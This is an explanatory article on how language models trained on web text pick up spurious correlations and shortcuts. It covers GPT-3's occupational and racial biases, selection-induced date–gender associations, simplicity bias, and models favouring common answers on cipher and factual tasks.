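# Spurious and unintended patterns in language models trained on web text, and why they are hard to see

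## What a spurious pattern is in a model trained to predict text

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers build one mainly by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts existing text well, and much of that text comes from the web. In the process, the model picks up grammar, facts and ways of solving problems, but also regularities that nobody wanted, such as a link between an occupation and one sex, or a stock phrase at the end of an answer. Some of these are harmless, but others produce wrong answers when the model is given text in which the regularity no longer holds. These are hard to notice beforehand because until then they help the model get things right.

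### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of "learning", which may be one token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing". Meta trained Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 distinct tokens, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text from all over the internet.

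The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model starts with random parameters. It receives a stretch of text from the corpus (the body of text that developers train it on) and gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training procedure then looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

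Here xᵢ is the token at position i, p is the probability the model gave it given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the N tokens of the text. If the model gave the real next token a probability of 90%, the penalty at that position is about 0.1. At 50% it is about 0.7, and at 1% about 4.6. An optimiser adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the corpus. Nobody has to label anything as right or wrong, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text.

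Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that a model that could represent any function would reach the lowest possible loss by copying the corpus's frequencies. If "The nurse said that" appears 1,000 times in a corpus and "she" comes next in 800 of them, the best prediction is 80% for "she". A model that gave "she" 50%, which might seem fairer or more cautious, would have a higher loss.

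Real models partly reproduce the statistics of their training corpus. Izzo compared the open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from the corpus they were trained on. For 20% of a test sample, the probabilities that the models and the counts gave to any set of next tokens differed by at most about half a percentage point. Agreement generally rose with model size and training, though a long tail of inputs showed large differences. The sample deliberately included many strings that recur in the corpus, so the 20% figure does not apply to text in general. Most strings of 20 tokens or more occur only once in the corpus. A new string has no count at all, so the model has to predict from looser regularities, and it learns the unwanted ones in the same way as the useful ones.

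### GPT-3 and the text nobody read

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the standard historical example, because its developers described both the data and some of its unwanted results in detail. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, on 300 billion tokens. The text came from five collections:

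| Collection | Share of the training mix | Times the model saw it | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2, pages collected by following links | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2, a collection of books from the internet | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1, a smaller collection of the same kind | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
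| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Brown and colleagues drew more often on the collections they judged to be of higher quality, so each collection's share of the training data is not proportional to its size. The model was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered web scrape.

Software did nearly all the choosing. The raw Common Crawl files came to 45 terabytes. The team trained a simple classifier to tell curated text (WebText, Wikipedia and books) from unfiltered web pages, scored every page with it, and kept mostly the high scorers, plus a random sample of the rest. Another program removed near-duplicates, leaving 570 gigabytes. No one at OpenAI could have learned which regularities the text contained by reading it, because a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need some 1,700 years to get through as much text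 as GPT-3 processed in training. Llama 3's corpus is about fifty times larger. The filter may also have added a few regularities, since it favored pages that resembled the curated text.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which post-training then turns into an assistant. In the standard procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe, developers first train the model on example prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model. Human raters then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers as the raters would, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that score higher.

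This later stage also introduces patterns. Tülu 3, an openly released assistant, tends to write "i hope it is correct" when it answers mathematics problems in two parts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this to a subset of the example answers that contained the phrase. A model trained on the same examples with the phrase removed never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. The phrase's frequency in the model's answers rose and fell with the number of examples that contained it.

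The Tülu phrase is an unintended pattern, which is a regularity in a model's behaviour that its developers did not aim for. It does not make any answer wrong. Spurious correlations are a narrower and more troublesome kind of unintended pattern.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and they vary together by chance or because a third thing causes both. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. There, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between an input's correct label and an attribute that is not essential to that label, such as the background of a photograph. Ordinary training minimises the average error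 regardless of which attributes the classifier uses, so if the background predicts the label and is easier to learn than the object, the classifier will rely on the background.

In a model trained to predict text, a spurious pattern is an association that holds in the training text but does not reflect what makes an answer correct, so it fails in some uses. When a model relies on such an association instead of the intended reasoning, researchers call it a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a very small example, a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when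 the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures perfectly well: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures shows that the researchers intended shape, and no test with the same layout can distinguish the three rules.

The older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, and a commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes fitting him with large blinders and having a questioner set problems from inside or outside the horse's field of vision. Hans answered 89% of 56 problems correctly when he could see the questioner, but only two of 35 when he could not. Questioners bent slightly forward after setting a problem and, at the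 right number of taps, unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, which was Hans's cue to stop.

An earlier round of the same test nearly obscured this because the blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeped, and the horse got 72% of those right. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans did not need to see.

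A model can learn such a cue without being trained for any particular task, and pass it on to systems built on top of it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined image models that had learned from large collections without task labels. One of them, trained on medical scans, treated two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had writing on them. A COVID-19 detector built on that model was 88.6% accurate overall, but on scans from the more varied of its two sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not have the disease. The numbers do not carry over to text, because these are image models and Kauffmann and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the particular training methods. But a flaw that a language model picks up in general training can likewise turn up in every application that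 developers build on it.

### Why the definition is harder for a language model

In the stars and moons example, the researcher has chosen a target and can say which features should determine it, but pretraining has no such specified target. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes next-token prediction as a sequence of classification problems, one at each position, with the entire vocabulary as the set of classes. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) think this blurs the line between meaningful and spurious features. They therefore restrict their experiments to ordinary classification, and they remark that the field has little formal theory of spurious correlations in language tasks.

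The size of the vocabulary is probably the lesser problem, though. In the invented corpus, "she" follows "The nurse said that" four times in five, so 80% for "she" is a correct prediction of that text. But suppose a user asks the same model to translate a Turkish sentence about a nurse, and an earlier paragraph makes clear that the nurse is a man. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the model has to use that paragraph to choose between them. If it writes "she", the same regularity that was correct for predicting web text has overridden the evidence about this particular nurse.

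Every regularity in the corpus is real for the purpose of predicting the corpus, except for flukes, which turn up in one sample of text and would not turn up in the next. Brown and colleagues raise the worry that GPT-3's loss might have fallen only because the model learned "spurious details" of that sort, and answer that lower loss went along with better results across a broad range of tasks. That is a fair answer to the worry that such details explain all of the improvement, but it leaves open how much of what the model learned was of no use to anyone.

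Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see how researchers use the word "spurious". Only 12 of them (4%) relied on the causal definition from statistics. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes harm (80), or is something a person would not use (53). A paper could be counted in more than one category. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user intends. They also give an example of a correlation that is spurious under the causal definition but still useful. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, but someone could predict the tides fairly well by measuring the light.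 Pretraining rewards correlations like this one as readily as causal ones.

A pattern in a language model is spurious only relative to a use. Anyone looking for such patterns first has to say what the model is for, and a general-purpose assistant has thousands of uses.

### Narrow data, broad data

Brown and colleagues had spurious correlations in mind when they designed GPT-3. The usual practice in 2020 was to fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. They argued that a model has more room to exploit spurious correlations when it can express more rules and when its training data are narrower. Fine-tuning a very large model on a small, uniform dataset creates both conditions. They proposed skipping fine-tuning and describing the task in the prompt, with a few worked examples or none.

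The argument rested on earlier studies of other models, since the team did not fine-tune GPT-3. Mateos Salles and colleagues have since shown that narrow data can strongly affect a model. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added components and leaves the original parameters unchanged, and inserted a single date into every training example of one class. At test time they put such a date into all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had carried the date in training, whereas a model without the planted dates had split the texts 14,003 to 10,997. The correlation was artificial and perfect, so we can infer little from this result about how often accidental correlations occur in real datasets.

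Prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it avoids this problem. Brown and colleagues list avoiding spurious correlations among its advantages, "unless they occur very broadly across the large corpus of pre-training data". Their own measurements indicate that this exception covers many cases.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on prompts such as "The detective was a", using 388 occupations, and compared the probabilities that a male or a female word would come next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. Legislator, banker and sheriff leaned strongly male, while nurse, midwife and receptionist leaned female. The average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio was −1.11, which (with natural logarithms) makes male words about three times as likely. Adding "incompetent" before the occupation barely changed the average, to −1.15, but adding "competent" moved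 it to −2.14, making male words more than eight times as likely. Few users, if any, would want the word "competent" to have this effect.

Larger models seemed to do better on a related test of working out whom a pronoun referred to. The largest GPT-3 was the most accurate version, at 64%. It was also the only one that was more accurate with female pronouns than with male ones (81.7% against 76.7%) when the pronoun referred to the person named by occupation.

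To study how GPT-3 described people, the team sampled 800 short continuations per prompt and counted words. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with female pronouns, compared with an average of about 24 for all the words counted. For race, the team scored how positive or negative the accompanying words were in seven versions of the model. "Asian" ranked highest in three versions and "Black" lowest in five, and the gaps were slightly smaller in the larger models. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" occurred at a higher rate with Islam than with other religions, and all three were among the 40 words most strongly associated with Islam in GPT-3.

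These results are from 2020, and far stronger models have since replaced GPT-3. Even for GPT-3, they need to be interpreted with some care. Brown and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They asked the model about race directly, and their scoring counts a sober passage about slavery as negative words near "Black". They measured what the model produced but didn't count the same pairings in the training text, so we can't tell from the figures which pages an association came from, or how many pages it took to create it.

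## How web text produces false associations and why training keeps them

A false association can enter a corpus without anyone writing anything false. Websites use recurring formats and phrases, people write about only a small part of the world, and the same text appears on many pages. As a result, words occur together even when the things they refer to are not connected in that way. Training reinforces these associations because they help the model predict the text.

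### Common causes, missing text and repetition

Two features of a text often occur together because something else causes both. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that reads doctors' notes from several hospitals and predicts a diagnosis. One hospital may see more cases of the disease because it specialises in it, and may also begin every note with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate then predicts the disease in the training data. The classifier makes more mistakes at a new hospital because the boilerplate no longer predicts the disease there. Statisticians call a common cause like the hospital a confounder.

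Websites in a web corpus are like the hospitals. Each has its own subjects, layout, spelling and tone, and a model can learn to predict any of these from any other. This often helps, since a page that opens with a list of ingredients usually goes on to cooking instructions. It can do harm when a user asks about the subject of one kind of site in the style of another.

Text also tends to leave out what everyone knows, because people write to inform each other. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens all the time but rarely appears in print. This gap between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world is called reporting bias. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), "yellow banana" is a less likely word pair than "green banana", so a model that relied only on these pairs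 would get the usual colour of bananas wrong.

Developers then filter the web text for quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured text by authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds, although the statistical model behind this finding explained only a small part of the variation in quality scores.

Repetition gives some coincidences far more weight than others. Site templates put the same menus, disclaimers and sign-offs around thousands of pages, and sites copy each other's articles. The training loss counts every copy, so if 1,000 sites reprint an article, a chance pairing of words in it weighs as much as one that 1,000 writers came up with independently. Developers remove many duplicates, but they also repeat text on purpose. In GPT-3's training mix, this gave a sentence in Wikipedia nearly eight times the weight of a sentence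 on an ordinary web page, and any imbalance in which people Wikipedia covers got the same extra weight.

### Dates, places and pronouns

Selection can create an association between two things that are unrelated in the world. Suppose that half the people in every generation are women, and that an encyclopedia has an article on one in 1,000 men, whatever their birth year. It covers one in 10,000 women born in 1850 and one in 2,000 women born in 1950. Women then make up 9% of the entries for people born in 1850 and 33% of those for people born in 1950. A reader who knew only this encyclopedia would conclude that only 9% of people born in 1850 were women.

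McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for associations of this kind in real models. The hypothesis takes the form of a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect:

text ← date → access → inclusion in the corpus

pronoun ← gender → access

The period a person lived in and their gender both affect whether they had access to the resources that make someone notable enough for a Wikipedia biography. Neither affects the other, but the corpus contains only people who had access. If someone in the corpus lived when few women had access, that is evidence that the person is a man. Statisticians call a shared effect such as access a collider. Looking only at cases where the effect occurred makes its causes correlate, even if they are independent in the population.

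McMilin tested how dates and places affect the gender of the words predicted by BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, two models trained to fill in blanks in sentences. Each kind of cue was tested on more than 700 short texts, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", which contain no information about gender. For dates between 1801 and 2011, the probability of a female word rose with the year, with a correlation of 0.83 in BERT and 0.76 in RoBERTa, while the probability of a male word barely fell. For places, McMilin used the ten lowest-ranked and ten highest-ranked countries in a World Economic Forum ranking of gender equality. Along the fitted lines, going from Afghanistan, the lowest, to Iceland, the highest, raised the probability of a female word in BERT by about 7 percentage points and lowered that of a male word by about 11. In RoBERTa, both shifts were about 5 points.

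To check whether selection explains these shifts, McMilin trained a smaller BERT further on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies with the gendered words hidden. The date had a stronger effect in that model, so the biographies do contain the pattern. McMilin also ran a check with the names of Reddit forums, since RoBERTa's training text included pages that Reddit users had linked to and BERT's did not. When McMilin put the names into the sentences, ordered by the share of women among each forum's commenters, the slope for female words was 0.071 in RoBERTa and 0.006 in BERT. This fits the selection hypothesis, but the two models differ in other ways, some of the forum names may themselves suggest a gender, and McMilin calls for more robust testing.

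McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, extended the work to models up to GPT-3.5. Across a more than thousandfold range of sizes, the number of parameters had little influence on the effect of dates. Post-training seemed to matter more. Another test compared sentences that settle the gender with sentences that leave it open. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun has to refer to the man. With "patient" instead of "man", it could be either "he" or "she". McMilin added an early date and then a late one to each sentence, and measured how far the probability of a female pronoun moved, in percentage points:

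| The doctor told … that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3.5, trained on example answers | GPT-3.5, also trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| the woman | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| someone | 10.5 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| the patient | 12.3 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 26.7 |

These are four of the 480 sentences in the test, and the pattern was less clear in the rest. McMilin classified a sentence as leaving the gender open if the shift was more than half a point. Averaged over the two kinds of sentence, this rule was right about 85% of the time for the GPT-3.5 version trained on example answers, but only 60% for GPT-3. Even so, the dates usually had the most influence when the sentence gave the model no better evidence. McMilin describes such correlations as a last resort, unlike shortcuts, which a model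 uses even though the right evidence is available. Developers can easily miss these last-resort correlations, since a test made up of questions with definite answers would rarely reveal them.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose that in sentences of some kind "she" follows in 90% of cases and "he" in 10%. A model that ignores the kind of sentence and gives each word 50% pays −ln 0.5 = 0.693 every time. The unit is the nat, which is what the loss comes out in with natural logarithms. A model that uses the pattern pays on average

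0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats.

Using the pattern lowers the average loss by 0.368 nats per sentence. At each step, the optimiser raises the score of "she" in proportion to 0.9 − p, where p is the model's current probability for it. The increase is large when p is 50% and falls to zero at 90%. Above 90%, the optimiser lowers the score instead, because the average loss starts to rise again, reaching 0.470 nats at 99%.

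The loss depends on how well the model predicts the next token, regardless of why a pattern holds. Training therefore treats patterns involving nurses, dates or a particular website's boilerplate the same way if they predict the next token equally well. As long as the corpus stays the same, a model can drop the association between nurses and a pronoun without a higher loss only if something else in the sentence predicts the pronoun at least as well.

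### How a very small skew becomes learnable

Most skews in a corpus are much weaker than 90:10. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that weak ones matter too. They consider every correlation between a single word and the right answer spurious in a task that requires understanding language. For example, "amazing" can appear in a scathing review, so the word on its own should not decide whether a review is positive. They define a competency problem as a task in which every answer is equally likely given any single feature.

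Real datasets fall short of this because people collect them. Gardner and colleagues imagine someone who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but discards a fraction r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". The positive share of the remaining reviews with that word is 1/(2 − r). Discarding only 4% raises it from 50% to 51%. If the same person collects more reviews in the same way, the share stays at 51%, and the evidence for it grows. Their test statistic measures this evidence:

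z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of one answer among the examples with the word, p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, and n is the number of examples with the word. A 51:49 skew gives z = 0.2 on 100 examples, which could easily be chance, but z = 20 on a million examples, which chance would almost never produce.

Some spurious correlations come from sampling noise, as Ye and colleagues note. Gardner and colleagues tested whether 28,000 words were correlated with particular answers in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual 1% significance threshold, about 280 words would seem correlated with any one answer by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold, a z-score of about 5, and still found a very large number of words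 above it, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "there".

A skew can be detectable and still improve a model's predictions very little. At 51:49, using the skew reduces the loss by only 0.0002 nats per occurrence, but over a million occurrences this adds up to 200 nats. For small skews between two otherwise equally likely answers, the total reduction is about z²/2, where z is the skew's z-score, so z also indicates how much a pattern can reduce a model's loss over the whole corpus.

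To see whether models use such words, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. For each answer, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. The model gave the answer a higher probability on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, a different model showed a gap of 2.2 points. A single word is an unusual input, as they acknowledge, and the effect may be different within a full sentence.

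Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a correlation alone does not make a word spurious. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Only the pizza correlation is likely to break down on another site, because reviewers there may dislike pizza but are unlikely to mean "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that the balance Gardner and colleagues ask for would require writers to use negation exactly half the time. Telling harmful correlations from harmless ones therefore takes knowledge of the task.

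The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants to sort film reviews, but they want to know whether a machine understands language. Balancing the data is not an easy solution. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most spurious features in language tasks affect the right answer, as "amazing" does and "pizza" does not. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, while too much removes meaningful information.

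### Whether more text supplies the cure

One objection to the argument from scale is that a large and varied corpus corrects its own false patterns, because more text also brings more exceptions. For example, a model trained on enough reviews in which "amazing" is sarcastic could learn to use the rest of the sentence to interpret the word.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on MNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs similar to SNLI. When the two sentences in an MNLI pair share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. They then tested the models on HANS, a set of pairs designed to break that rule. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists.

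BERT without any pretraining got 49.9% on HANS, no better than guessing. With pretraining it got 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pretrained on about ten times as much text, got 77.1%. More text seemed to help, but so did the few training pairs in MNLI that break the rule. Only 727 pairs, fewer than one in 500, break it completely. Tu and colleagues removed pairs in which the second sentence did not follow despite sharing many words with the first, starting with the greatest overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were also close to guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

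Results were less encouraging on another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The training set had only 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. On a test made of such pairs, pretraining brought no clear gain: BERT scored 36.1% with it and 40.6% without. The pairs were longer and grammatically more complex than those in HANS, so the models probably needed more examples to learn from. Even so, the few examples in the training set had an effect. BERT scored 45.9% when trained on several tasks at once, and removing 228 of these examples from the roughly 364,000 question pairs lowered its score to 38.2%.

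Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes models better at learning from a few exceptions, but that they still need some. Their experiments used labelled datasets for fine-tuning, so applying this conclusion to web text is an inference. It suggests that variety in a corpus helps with a particular false pattern only if the corpus contains exceptions to that pattern and the model can learn something from them. In the earlier example, the 10% of sentences with "he" keep the model from giving "she" a probability of 100%. They can teach it where to write "he" only if they also differ from the "she" sentences in another way, such as mentioning a man's name.

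### Which of two features a model adopts

Often two features predict the answer equally well in training, as shape and position did with the stars and moons. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks then rely only on the simpler one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. In one of its datasets, each input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to identify the class, but the networks used the digit. In similar tests, scrambling all the more complex features did not change a network's output.

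Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, showed that networks can favor an easily extracted feature over a more reliable one. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In artificial data, one feature gave the right answer 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the 85% feature was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks relied on the 85% feature more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, while purely linear models were relatively free of it.

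Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice by treating learning as data compression. In their theory, a network ends up with the rule p that has the lowest total cost:

total cost = L(p) + N × (average loss under p)

L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, and N is the number of training examples. The more complicated a rule is, the more bits it has to save across the training examples to offset its description. The 90:10 pronoun pattern saves about 0.53 bits per sentence, so a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs about 1,900 sentences to save that many. A 51:49 skew with an equally long description would need about 3.5 million.

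Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. With little data, the networks relied on colour, a simple but unreliable cue, and with more data they switched to the shape of the digit. In another setup, they used shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks, which took a lot of memorising but identified the source of each picture. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The pictures were simple and their cues easy to separate, unlike those in web text. If the result carries over, a model trained on a huge corpus would lose crude shortcuts but also learn to recognise which website a text resembles and rely on whatever is usual there.

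A recent experiment compared how much Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, relies on different features of text. Researchers fine-tuned the model to tell code from prose, using data in which all the code examples were in Spanish and all the prose was in English. The model then sorted new passages by language, classifying Spanish prose as code and English code as prose.

The experiment covered 37 features in 663 pairs. Each feature received a strength, a single number that works much like a chess rating:

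log-odds that the model goes by A rather than B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

With strengths calculated from the other pairs, this formula correctly predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time. Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Both are visible throughout a passage, much like the highly available features in Hermann and colleagues' data. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. If a developer's examples of lies also happen to share a style, a classifier trained on them will probably learn the style.

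A single ranking of patterns does not fully explain which one the model learns. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedging ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. An AI system did part of the work, mainly by running experiments that a person had designed. That person thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, but gives the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

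The experiment also tested adding exceptions, such as English code with the label for code. Their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data, which is encouraging for training on large corpora. When the training data included a full set of passages with one of the two missing combinations, the model classified the other combination correctly in 69% of pairs. It failed mainly where the unintended feature was much stronger than the intended one, and most of those failures involved behaviours such as lying.

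## Answers pulled towards what the training text says most often

When a sentence leaves a pronoun open, a model can reasonably choose one based on frequencies in the corpus. But many questions have only one right answer, such as what a coded message says or who directed a film, and how often that answer appears on the web should make no difference. Language models still get common answers right more often than rare ones, and some of their mistakes replace a rare answer with a common one.

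### Ciphers and ordinary sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from the way developers train the models. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each token from the ones before it.) A model that continues text has to find an output that is probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

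The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong output, and the second then has no effect. But a trained model only approximates the first factor, so some wrong outputs keep a small probability there. If one of them is very common, the model can rate it as more likely than the right answer.

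For example, one of the coded messages in the study stood for "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model's decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end such a sentence. The model will then favour "own" by 50 to 1. GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

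McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on messages in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The most common version online is rot-13, a shift of 13 places that people use in forums to hide spoilers. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by swapping some words for unlikely ones, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy also fell when it put a reversed list of words back in order (from 97% to 53%) and when it translated Pig Latin into English (from 83% to 28%).

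Another test used ordinary sentences with a single word changed to a similarly spelled but implausible one, as with "owl". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the plausible word more often than the right one. GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of ten places, and it sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the formula's prediction that the less a model can work out from the input, the more its answer depends on what is common in general.

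The frequency of the task matters as well. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one place and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of two is no harder, but web text contains far fewer examples of it. Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rarer version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
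| Apply a formula | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

C4, a large web corpus, contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, the two orders are about equally common, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both (last row). The gap for words is therefore unlikely to come from a general difficulty with sorting backwards.

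These experiments used simple prompts that did not ask the model to work step by step. McCoy and colleagues argue only that rare outputs and tasks are harder for a language model, and they expected better prompting to raise the scores.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version on some of the same tasks. It did much better than the earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On the cipher task, it was 92% accurate for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens before answering when the right answer was improbable.

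The frequency of the task seemed to matter less. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions, often scoring close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. When the coded sentences were improbable, it was better with a shift of 13 than with 12. Even where accuracy was the same, the number of tokens o1 used sometimes differed. It formed nearly all the acronyms correctly from either first or second letters, but used far more tokens for second letters.

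So training for reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model still writes its chain of thought one probable token at a time, or because, when it weighs up several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that leads to a more familiar answer. The exact scores are out of date, since today's models are far more capable than o1 was. A model that can write and run a short program could also avoid the problem on tasks like these, but a program can't calculate who someone's sister is. On factual questions, the popularity of the fact still makes a difference to models as recent as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

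### Facts that the corpus repeats

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how repetition affects factual knowledge by testing OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public, at different points in its training. They asked it about 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages, and counted the documents that mentioned both parts of each fact (here, France and Paris). After 400,000 training steps, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was weak at 10,000 steps but already strong at 30,000.

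Document counts are less useful for predicting whether the model knows a particular fact. In English, the best simple rule predicted a correct answer if at least 108 documents mentioned both parts of the fact, and it was right for 82% of the facts. Predicting a correct answer every time would have worked almost as well, because the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly.

A rare fact may also differ from a common one in other ways, for example by being more complicated. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, avoided this problem by stating the same fact in two directions. OLMo2-13B accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul, who is far less famous, has a sibling named Diego.

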